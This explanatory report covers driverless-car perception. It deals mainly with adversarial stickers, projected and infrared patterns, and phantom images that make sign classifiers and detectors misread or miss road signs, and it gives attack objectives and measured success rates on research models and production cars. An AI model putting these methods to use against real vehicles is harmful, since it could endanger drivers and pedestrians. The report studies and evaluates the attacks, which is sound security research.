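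Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026, but neither it nor a decision by the agency appears to have become public by the autumn. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A better-timed alert to the driver, the main issue in the FSD case, would not help in such a car.

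### Waymo's driverless cars in fog

Shortly before 6 a.m. on 11 April 2023, five Waymo cars stopped in heavy fog on a residential street in San Francisco. Jalopnik's *Waymo Cars Don't Work In Heavy Fog* (2023) reports that they had pulled over so close together that nobody could get past. They drove on within minutes, when the fog began to clear. Waymo said the cars had encountered very dense fog and determined that they should pull over, and that it planned software updates to improve how they handled fog and parking.

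The cars detected the fog and avoided a crash, so degradation detection apparently worked. They caused trouble by stopping together, whereas a single car at the kerb would have been a minor nuisance. Cars with the same software in the same fog are likely to make the same decision at the same time, so an operator has to plan for the whole fleet, for example by spreading out the places where its cars may stop.

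In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025), Waymo wrote that its system "successfully navigates rain, fog, sandstorms, and freezing temperatures". It gave no test results with this claim and has apparently not published a visibility below which its cars must stop.

Waymo does restrict its service in other weather. It monitors forecasts and live conditions and may pause service during intense rain, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). In November 2026 it suspended service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of expected heavy rain and flooding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). It had tightened its weather limits that spring after several of its cars drove into floodwater, including an empty one that was swept into a creek.

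A forecast has the advantage of not depending on the car's own sensors. But it would be less precise for fog, which can fill one valley and leave the next clear, so a driverless car would still need to recognise fog on the road.

### What the safety rules require

Current rules mostly let manufacturers decide how much fog is too much. The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a working camera failing to make out a pedestrian in fog. Manufacturers who follow it have to identify the conditions that trigger such failures and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the standard sets no minimum visibility.

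UN Regulation 157 is more specific. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires them to detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and to compensate. A system can slow down, stay off or hand control back to the driver. If it asks the driver to take over, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The original version, for speeds up to 60 km/h, required a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, just above the 44-metre stopping distance at 60 km/h on the assumptions used above. The regulation doesn't apply to Level 2 systems such as FSD.

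Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers, so its 2026 tests can influence manufacturers but can't keep a car off the road. Before the 2026 revision, its protocols for automatic emergency braking called for dry weather and more than a kilometre of visibility, which excluded fog as meteorologists define it. A good score under those protocols therefore doesn't show that a car will brake for a pedestrian in fog.

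## How can a small change to a road sign make a recogniser misread it?

An attacker can use a computer to find a change to a road sign that raises a model's score for a wrong answer, then make that change to the real sign. Since 2017, researchers have used posters, stickers and light to make models misread stop signs or miss them. How well this works depends heavily on the type of model. A classifier only has to name the type of sign in a picture that shows little else, while a detector first has to find the sign in a whole street scene. Fairly modest stickers have fooled small classifiers, but detectors have mostly failed only when the changes were conspicuous and designed for that particular detector.

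### The search for a harmful change

To train a model, engineers keep the pictures fixed and adjust the weights until the loss is low. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. Let x be a picture of the sign, f the model, δ the change to the picture and y* the wrong answer the attacker wants. A mask M is 1 where the attacker may alter the sign and 0 everywhere else. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

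L(f(x + M × δ), y*) + λ × ‖M × δ‖.

The loss L is low when the model outputs y*. The second term measures the size of the change, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping it faint. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can instead raise the loss for the correct label.

A very simple model shows how small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose it distinguishes stop signs from 45 mph signs in pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "stop" if the total is above 0. In this example, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the total for an untouched stop sign is 3.

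The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. That is about 5 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, which few people would notice. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 3.07, to −0.07, so the model classifies the sign as "speed limit 45". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.06. This is why a model can correctly read a sign with dirt or ordinary graffiti on it but misread one with a pattern that somebody has computed.

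If the attacker can alter only a tenth of the picture, each value in that area has to change by 0.2, or 51 steps, for the same effect. A change that strong is easy to see, so stickers on a sign are usually visible, and attackers try to make them look harmless instead.

A neural network behaves much like a weighted sum for very small changes to its input. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value, takes the place of the weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate it exactly. The gradient soon becomes misleading for larger changes, so the attacker usually takes many small steps and recalculates it after each one.

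### Why a change that works in a file can fail on a real sign

On the road, the attacker controls the sign but not the camera's pixels. If a printed pattern makes one spot slightly brighter and the next slightly darker, both spots may fall on the same pixel and cancel out when the camera is twice as far away. A different angle shifts the pattern across the pixels, sun and shade change its brightness, and printers can't reproduce every colour.

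Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, measured how distance affects such attacks. They altered 100 cropped photographs of stop signs to hide the signs from the detector YOLO, printed them on small sheets and photographed the sheets. With one attack method, YOLO found 29 per cent of the altered signs and 65 per cent of the untouched ones from half a metre away. From 1.5 metres, it found 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent of the untouched ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

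Greater distance does not always help the detector. Lu and colleagues also tested 30 signs with coarser patterns designed to fool a classifier. With one method, YOLO found 47 per cent of these signs from half a metre but only 7 per cent from 1.5 metres. It found 30 per cent of the untouched signs from 1.5 metres.

Lu and colleagues then fixed larger printed signs, still smaller than real ones, to an actual stop sign and drove towards it with the YOLO detector running in the car. YOLO rarely misread an altered sign. In one case it reported a sports ball, but only in two frames. They argued that a car could read the sign correctly by taking a majority vote over its frames. However, they had designed each pattern for a single picture and left open whether anyone could find one that works from most viewpoints.

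Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that this is possible, at least against a classifier. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, averages the objective over many simulated views. Let t be one way in which the camera might see the object, with a certain distance, angle and brightness, and let T be the range of such views. With the mask from above, the attacker minimises

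E[L(f(t(x + M × δ)), y*)] + λ × ‖M × δ‖,

where E is the average over views t drawn at random from T. Athalye and colleagues used no mask, and they measured the size of the change as it appears in each view.

Suppose one pattern makes the model 90 per cent sure of the wrong answer close up but less than 1 per cent sure from further away, giving losses of about 0.1 and 5. Another pattern makes it 74 per cent sure close up and 67 per cent sure from further away, giving losses of 0.3 and 0.4. A search that uses only the close view picks the first pattern, because its loss there is lower. If the search averages the losses over both views, it gets 2.55 for the first pattern and 0.35 for the second, so it picks the second, which works from both distances.

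In a simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 photographs and tested each one under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, size, brightness, noise and position. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4 per cent of these views. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. It was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs classified as an espresso and 10 as a baseball.

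Fooling a recogniser from more viewpoints generally takes a larger change. Athalye and colleagues measured the colour difference and found that the changes to simulated solid objects were about a hundred times larger than those to flat pictures.

### Stickers that turned a stop sign into a speed limit

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the same kind of averaging to full-size road signs. They combined simulated views with real photographs taken from different distances and angles, because simulation can miss physical effects. Their objective also penalised colours that printers reproduce badly. They confined some of the changes to stickers that resemble graffiti, which most people ignore.

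They attacked two classifiers they had built. LISA-CNN is a small network that recognises 17 types of US sign and got 91 per cent of its test pictures right. GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and got 95.7 per cent right.

In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 metres away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign from a car approaching from about 76 metres away at up to 20 miles per hour, and used every tenth frame. A picture counted as a success only if the classifier gave the intended wrong answer and had read the untouched sign correctly.

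| Change | Classifier | Intended reading | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern across a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti words on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 67% | – |
| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 88% |
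| Faded arrow on a right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73% | – |

These rates are high, but each stationary figure comes from only 15 photographs, and even 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate of about 80 per cent. Some wrong answers also had low scores. The classifier read the right-turn sign as a stop sign in 11 photographs, but the score reached 0.5 in only one of them, so a system that rejected scores below 0.5 would have discarded the other ten. It would still have missed the right-turn sign, because the classifier never gave the correct answer.

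The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped more randomly, with most of the sign still in view, the abstract stickers produced the intended reading in 70 per cent of cases for LISA-CNN and 60 per cent for GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong reading, the rates were 90 per cent for LISA-CNN and 100 per cent for GTSRB-CNN.

### The dispute over detectors

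A car's camera captures whole scenes rather than cropped signs. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on pictures and videos that Eykholt and colleagues had made. Both detectors found the altered stop signs about as well as the real ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several possible reasons why altered signs that fool a classifier don't fool a detector. Cropping a sign closely and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels, as is done for the classifier, removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which would otherwise disturb the pattern. A detector's boxes are usually slightly off, so the pattern appears in a different place within each box. YOLO also uses at least 64 by 64 pixels for each prediction and takes in some of the sign's surroundings. Lu and colleagues claimed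 only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the stickers were less likely to work in this test. The test showed that they didn't work on other models, but to find out whether detectors were safe, researchers had to attack one directly.

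Within two months, three of the four sceptics had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for patterns that lowered Faster R-CNN's score for a stop sign across many video frames. When they pasted their first pattern into videos digitally, the detector found the sign in only 1 of 110 frames. When they printed the pattern and fixed it to a real sign, the detector found the sign in 121 of 185 frames (65 per cent). It found a smaller, unaltered sign nearby in 58 per cent of frames, so the printed pattern had no clear effect.

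A much more extreme pattern reduced detection from 74 per cent for the untouched sign to 37 per cent. Even this pattern often failed close up. The detector found the altered sign in 48 of 51 nearby frames when the sky was behind the sign. Patterns that covered only part of the sign worked occasionally at best. Lu and colleagues suggested that having to predict a box around the sign gives a detector some natural protection.

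Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) were more successful in *ShapeShifter*. Faster R-CNN can still find a sign if it reads even one of its proposed regions correctly, so the researchers averaged the loss over all these regions as well as over simulated views. They changed only the red part of the sign and left the white letters intact so that people could still read it.

Three bold patterns on a stop sign were photographed from 15 indoor positions up to 12 metres away. In 73 to 93 per cent of the photographs, Faster R-CNN either detected nothing or had something other than a stop sign as its top detection. With fainter versions of the patterns, this happened in 13 to 53 per cent.

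Chen and colleagues then drove towards each bold sign from about 60 metres at 5 to 15 miles per hour, with a real stop sign next to it for comparison. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in every frame, but detected the altered signs in 1 of 1,217 frames. In most of the other frames it detected nothing where the altered sign was, and in some it labelled the sign a person or a sports ball.

The patterns were much less effective against other detectors. One pattern hid the sign from Faster R-CNN throughout the drive-by test, but six of the seven other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 indoor photographs of that pattern. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a person would probably notice the changes but not mistake the sign for anything else.

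Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, the group behind the 2017 stickers, also attacked object detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes an attack designed to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2, which scores 1,805 possible boxes in every picture. The sign is detected if even one box scores above the threshold, so the attack minimises the highest stop-sign score among all the boxes, averaged over many simulated positions and rotations of the sign.

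They filmed the altered signs from 9 metres away until the sign left the picture, and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, for which they hadn't designed the patterns. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector failed to find the stop sign:

| Change | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | YOLO v2 | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| Two stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0% | 63.5% |
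| Poster over the whole sign | Faster R-CNN | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | Faster R-CNN | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The attack carried over to Faster R-CNN fairly well indoors but much less outdoors. The figures for Faster R-CNN may be too high because it reported only objects with a score of at least 80 per cent. These counts include no untouched signs, so they don't show in how many frames the detectors would have missed the sign anyway.

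Another problem is that these videos start 9 metres from the sign. With the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car can stop within that distance only from about 20 km/h or less, so a faster car would have to detect the sign before the videos begin. The drive-by test of Chen and colleagues is better evidence, because it began at 60 metres and had a real sign for comparison.

Eykholt and colleagues also tried an appearing attack, placing stickers on a wall and a cupboard. From within 3 metres, YOLO v2 falsely detected stop signs there in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. They had spent less time on this attack and called the results preliminary. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) tested hiding and appearing attacks on the newer YOLO v3 and on Faster R-CNN, and also measured success as a share of video frames.

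By 2018 researchers had shown that a printed pattern can hide a stop sign from a detector in a moving car. But Lu and colleagues were right that a detector is much harder to fool than a classifier. Their argument about voting also remains relevant, because in the simulated drives described earlier, even an attack that succeeded in 71 per cent of frames never made the car cross the stop line. All the detectors in this dispute were publicly available models, so the results don't show how the software in production cars would react.

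### Logos, shadows and infrared light

An attack can also start from an arbitrary picture, such as a logo, instead of a real sign. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) search for a change to such a picture that makes the classifier read it as a traffic sign. A driver sees an advertisement and has no reason to suspect anything.

Sitawarin and colleagues also proposed signs made with lenticular printing, which shows different pictures from different angles. A driver and a camera in different positions could see different signs. The model may correctly read the picture that reaches the camera, so making the model more robust would not help. Attackers can also write commands on a sign to mislead models that read text.

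Light can change a sign's appearance without leaving anything on it. Zhong and colleagues did this with shadows in 2022, and Hsiao and colleagues did it with natural light in 2024. People can see both effects but may not find a shadow on a sign suspicious.

Near-infrared light is invisible to people, but a camera can record it unless a filter blocks it. In 2024, Sato and colleagues used reflections of an infrared laser to attack sign recognition. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues replaced the laser with a projected pattern for less than 50 dollars, and could choose which wrong sign the model would output. They found that their attack succeeded more often than earlier methods in bright light and at a range of distances and angles.

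Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a near-infrared display that flashes parts of a picture so quickly that a camera merges them into one. An attacker can switch the display on remotely and change what it shows, whereas a sticker affects every car that passes and remains as evidence. Kühr and colleagues tested two types of sign and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres, and report high success rates. On the assumptions used earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs about 33 metres to stop, so it would have to recognise a stop sign before reaching the tested range. Misreading a speed limit at 20 metres could still matter, because the car obeys the limit after passing the sign.

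The attacker can also alter the camera instead of the sign. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with small dots that goes on the camera, so the attacker has to reach the car.

### Are the test models too easy to fool?

Researchers have tested many road sign attacks on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the two classifiers used in the 2017 sticker experiments. Zhong and colleagues tested their shadows on both, and Hsiao and colleagues tested natural light. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) examined whether these models are unusually weak in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*.

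The researchers trained eight network designs on both US and German signs. Three of the designs, those of LISA-CNN, GTSRB-CNN and CNN-STN, were regular test models in attack research. The other five were general-purpose image networks of similar or smaller size. The researchers attacked each network with two kinds of pattern, one faint and greyish and the other clearly visible.

In digital tests, the general-purpose networks were usually harder to fool. With the faint pattern on a US stop sign, LISA-CNN classified the sign as a speed limit of 45 with 95 per cent confidence, while the general-purpose ResNet18 did so with 31 per cent. Two others, MobileNetv2 and ShuffleNetv2, didn't give the answer the attacker wanted for this sign with either pattern.

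Pavlitska and colleagues then printed the altered stop signs for the three standard designs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows the share of frames in which the network gave the attacker's answer:

| Network design | Training signs | Faint pattern | Visible pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | US | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB-CNN | US | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| CNN-STN | US | 0% | 0% |
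| LISA-CNN | German | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| GTSRB-CNN | German | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | German | 0% | 100% |

The faint pattern fooled the version of LISA-CNN trained on US signs in every frame, but fooled the version trained on German signs in fewer than 2 per cent of frames. The researchers suspect that the size of the training set explains the difference, as they had 6,834 US pictures of 16 types of sign and 51,839 German pictures of 43 types. High accuracy on normal signs did not protect the US version, which had read 99.7 per cent of untouched test pictures correctly.

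Tests on the standard models therefore make attacks look stronger than they would be against many other networks. The size of the difference is uncertain because Pavlitska and colleagues tested the general-purpose networks only on digital pictures. They also used the same attack settings for every network, and an attacker who tuned the attack to a tougher network might do better. Their success rate counts only the answer the attacker wanted, so a network with a rate of 0 per cent may still have misread the stop sign as something else.

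## Do altered signs fool cars that are on the road today?

Altered signs have fooled a few production cars, but most attacks that work on research models have failed on production cars. In the largest test so far, only 2 of 30 attempts to hide a real sign succeeded, both on the same car. False signs may be the bigger problem, since a disguised picture made two production cars display a nonexistent sign in 97 per cent of drives past the picture.

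### Thirty attacks on four recent cars

Wang and colleagues surveyed the 15 best-selling US brands for sign recognition, then borrowed or rented four cars and tried to keep them from detecting signs. To protect the manufacturers, they named five models without saying which one they hadn't tested: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra and a Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and a Hyundai Tucson from 2024. Two of the four cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits, which gave the team five functions to attack.

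The researchers picked three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models they weren't designed for. These were the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and a 2022 attack by Jia and colleagues that had reportedly fooled one unnamed car. Because the cars' software is secret, the researchers computed each attack on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would also work on the cars. With five functions to test, this gave 30 combinations of attack, detector and function.

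They ran the tests on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 metres away. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it. The last column of the table gives the result of a separate memory test.

| Car | Attacks that hid the stop sign | Attacks that hid the speed limit | Keeps a sign in memory for a minute |
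|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0 of 6 | no such function | no |
| Car 2 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 3 | no such function | 0 of 6 | yes |
| Car 4 | no such function | 0 of 6 | yes |

The two successful attacks worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar models. Jia and colleagues reported the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, but their attack failed on every car. Eykholt and colleagues reported the lowest, 18.9 per cent, for their stickers, but one version hid the stop sign from Car 2. An attack's success on other research models is evidently a poor predictor of which cars it will fool.

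Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that works on half of all approaches has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The low speed also gave the cars' software many more chances to find the sign. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and a camera running at 30 images a second records about 670 frames in that time. At 30 mph, it records about 110.

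Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate seems high because it includes every car sold by five brands, while they tested only one model from each of four.

They don't know why Car 2 was so easy to fool. Its maker may have set a high confidence threshold for stop signs to avoid false alarms, or the car may use an older model.

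### How a car's memory changes the odds

To find out why most attacks failed, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a real sign for one or three seconds, hid it, waited 20 to 60 seconds, then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 responded every time as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object after at most three seconds without detecting it. These cars apparently store a sign's type and position until they pass it, a design called spatial memorisation. Car 1 did not retain the sign for even 20 seconds.

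To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attacker has to prevent every detection that the car could store. Suppose the camera records 30 frames of the sign, the attack has a 90 per cent chance of working in each frame, independently of the others, and one detection is enough. The sign then stays hidden with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

An appearing attack has to work in only one frame. If it works in 10 per cent of frames, the probability that it fails in all 30 is 0.9³⁰, so it has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

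In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so their outcomes are not independent. If the 30 frames fall into five groups of six, and all the frames in a group have the same outcome, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, and the appearing attack with probability 41 per cent. If all 30 frames share one outcome, the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent respectively. Similarity between frames therefore makes hiding attacks more likely to succeed and appearing attacks less likely.

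Changes in distance have the opposite effect. A hiding attack that works in every frame except three at one particular distance has an average success rate of 90 per cent, but it fails on every approach. An appearing attack that works only in those three frames always succeeds, even though its average is 10 per cent.

The result also depends on how much evidence the car needs before it stores a sign. If it needs three detections in a row and the frames are independent, the hiding attack succeeds on about 97.5 per cent of approaches and the appearing attack on 2.5 per cent, which reverses the first result. Carmakers don't publish how much evidence their cars need. One second was enough in the parking test, but the researchers didn't try anything shorter.

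Wang and colleagues put the required time into a formula. Let d be the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v its speed and t the time it needs to store the sign. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) chances to do so. If an attack works with probability f at each chance, the probabilities of success are

hiding: fᵐ, appearing: 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ.

If f changes with distance, the product of the rates for each stretch of road replaces the single factor f. Suppose a car drives at 30 mph and can detect the sign from 30 metres, and f is 90 per cent. A hiding attack then succeeds on 79 per cent of approaches if t is one second, but on less than 1 per cent if t is a twentieth of a second.

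Some attacks make the car misread a sign instead of missing it. Their success depends on whether the car replaces an earlier reading with a later one. If it does, an attacker who alters a speed limit sign needs to fool the car just before it passes the sign. If it doesn't, the car keeps its first reading, so the attack has to work from far away.

Memory can't fully explain why the hiding attacks failed. Car 1 has no such memory, yet none of the six attacks hid a stop sign from it, and the only car that was fooled does have one. Differences between the cars' own detectors and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

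### Published success rates, recalculated

Wang and colleagues also used the formula to reassess the published attacks. They printed the altered stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away and measured how often research detectors missed them. They then estimated how often each attack would succeed over a car's whole approach to the sign, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second.

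| Hiding attack | Own detector, per frame | Own detector, whole approach | Six other detectors, per frame | Six other detectors, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The "own detector" is the one the attack was designed for. Even against that detector, two of the three attacks would hide the sign on fewer than 7 per cent of approaches, although they work in about half of all frames. The stickers of Eykholt and colleagues hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where a car with a memory would detect it.

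A car that detects the sign that late would still display it, but might not stop in time. At 30 mph, the simulated car described earlier needed 15 metres to brake, so first detecting a stop sign at 10 metres would be too late. The formula counts this late detection as a failed attack, so it probably understates the danger of attacks that work only at long range.

The recalculation also changes which type of attack looks more dangerous. On the detector it was designed for, the hiding attack in *Seeing isn't Believing* works in about three times as many frames as the paper's appearing attack. Over a car's whole approach, however, the estimated success rate is 45 per cent for hiding and 88 per cent for appearing. On other detectors, the estimates are 12 per cent for hiding and 64 per cent for appearing.

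Some refinements also lose most of their value. *Seeing isn't Believing* proposed placing a small pattern for close range inside a larger one for long range. In the new measurements, this raised the per-frame success of an appearing attack from under 70 to over 80 per cent, but the estimated success over a whole approach rose only from 98.2 to 100 per cent.

### A false sign disguised as a picture

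The test on four cars covered only hiding attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of an appearing attack on two production cars from leading brands. The method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a picture that looks like a logo or street art but that a detector classifies as a road sign.

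The researchers printed each picture on a poster 60 centimetres square and drove past it ten times in each arrangement, with the poster in front of the car or off to one side. Between runs, they drove the car away from the site to clear its memory. The attack succeeded in 97 per cent of runs. One car displayed a false speed limit of 5 km/h, and the other displayed a false warning of children crossing.

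This fits the prediction that memory helps appearing attacks but doesn't confirm it, because a car without memory would probably have displayed the false speed limit too. In a separate outdoor test with a research detector, the false speed limit worked in 97 to 99 per cent of frames, by day and by night. The picture designed to pass as a stop sign would have been a better test because it was less reliable, working in 85 per cent of frames in sunshine and 48 per cent at night, but one of the two cars couldn't display stop signs.

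The disguise only partly worked. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the DiffSign picture showed a real sign, and 41 per cent thought it was likely to appear in daily life.

In the road tests, an observer in the back seat checked only whether the cars displayed the false signs, not whether they braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where the car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the pictures made with earlier methods. They attribute the difference to detection range, because in a separate test a detector recognised one of the older pictures only from about 15 metres away. A single detection is enough to display a sign, but to stop for one, the car must also detect it early enough to react.

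### From a missed sign to a missed stop

A car can fail to show a sign's symbol on its dashboard without committing a traffic violation. In the 2023 simulation described earlier, published attacks never made the car cross the stop line. Wang and colleagues traced this to two weaknesses in how researchers had designed the attacks.

One weakness of earlier attacks was that they gave equal weight to every size at which the sign appears to the camera. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = FL/D pixels wide, where F is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size falls as 1/s², so a car records about four times as many frames with the sign 30 pixels wide as with the sign 60 pixels wide. Earlier attackers therefore spent too much of their effort on close views.

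The other weakness was the choice of distances. Once the car is too close to stop, it no longer matters whether it detects the sign. Beyond a certain range the detector misses even an untouched sign. Wang and colleagues limited the search to the stretch in between and weighted the sizes correctly. The table shows how often the simulated car crossed the line in ten runs at each speed:

| Attack | Detector | Speed | Original design | Redesigned |
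|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

At 35 mph, the car needs about 20 metres to brake. Between 20 and 25 metres, the original attack on YOLO v5 hid the sign in 12 per cent of frames, and the redesigned one hid it in 93 per cent. At 25 mph, the car can stop from much closer, where the sign is large and hard to hide. The 10 per cent in the table required an extra adjustment to the pattern, and the car never crossed the line without it.

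The original attacks also caused some violations. In a further test at 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused none if the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 3.4 metres per second squared, the car crossed the line in 20 per cent of runs with one tracker setting and 50 per cent with another. A T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs even before the researchers redesigned it, so the reassuring result for stop signs doesn't extend to pedestrians.

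A real car would be harder to attack than the simulated one. The researchers knew which detector they were attacking, and the simulated car had a tracker but no lasting memory of signs. The later test on production cars left out the redesigned attacks because nobody had shown that they work on detectors the attacker doesn't know. It is therefore still unknown whether these attacks would make a production car run a stop sign.

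### Black tape and phantom signs

McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes the best-known demonstration on a production car. Researchers at the security company attacked two 2016 Teslas, which read signs with a camera made by the supplier Mobileye. They started with four computer-generated stickers on a 35 mph sign and removed them one at a time. Finally, a single piece of black tape about 5 centimetres long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, made the camera read the sign as 85.

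One of the cars could take its cruise-control speed from the sign, and it began to accelerate, but only when the driver switched on cruise control by double-tapping the lever. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both cars sped up by 50 miles per hour, but according to McAfee the driver braked well before reaching 85. The tape was more like a forged digit than the computed patterns used in most attack research.

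McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in autumn 2019. Both were grateful for the research but announced no plans to fix the cars already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled such signs, and in a test that McAfee calls very limited, the tape did not fool a 2020 car with the latest version. Tesla's newest cars had by then stopped using Mobileye cameras and didn't appear to read signs. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Mobileye also said that autonomous cars would use crowdsourced maps as well as sensors.

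Also in 2020, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues fooled cars with projected and on-screen images in *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance systems). They hid a stop sign in a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. In earlier tests, they projected road signs onto trees and other surfaces at night. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, then showed the driver a wrong speed limit, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*.

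Accounts differ on how briefly the picture can appear and still fool a car. The researchers' page gives 125 milliseconds for the stop sign that halted the Tesla. Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”* gives thresholds of 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye device and 400 for the Tesla. A driver could easily miss a picture shown for even 400 milliseconds.

A phantom contains no adversarial pattern. The software correctly recognises a picture of a sign but doesn't check whether the sign is a solid object. The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but they could not have detected a solid object because none was there. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla had programmed the car to trust the camera when only the camera detects something, as a precaution.

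According to the researchers, Mobileye told them that there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", because the device had recognised an image of a sign. Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* reports that Tesla declined to comment because some of the tests had used an experimental stop-sign function.

The phantom tests covered two generations of Tesla's hardware, and the tape test covered an older one. These tests prove that altered and false signs have fooled cars sold to the public, but the tests are too old to show how cars now on sale would react.

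### How serious is the threat?

An attacker usually has to defeat more than sign recognition to cause a crash. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car that misses a stop sign will still sense cross traffic and brake. This safeguard works only if the car senses the crossing vehicle in time, which a building or hedge may prevent, and it doesn't correct a misread speed limit.

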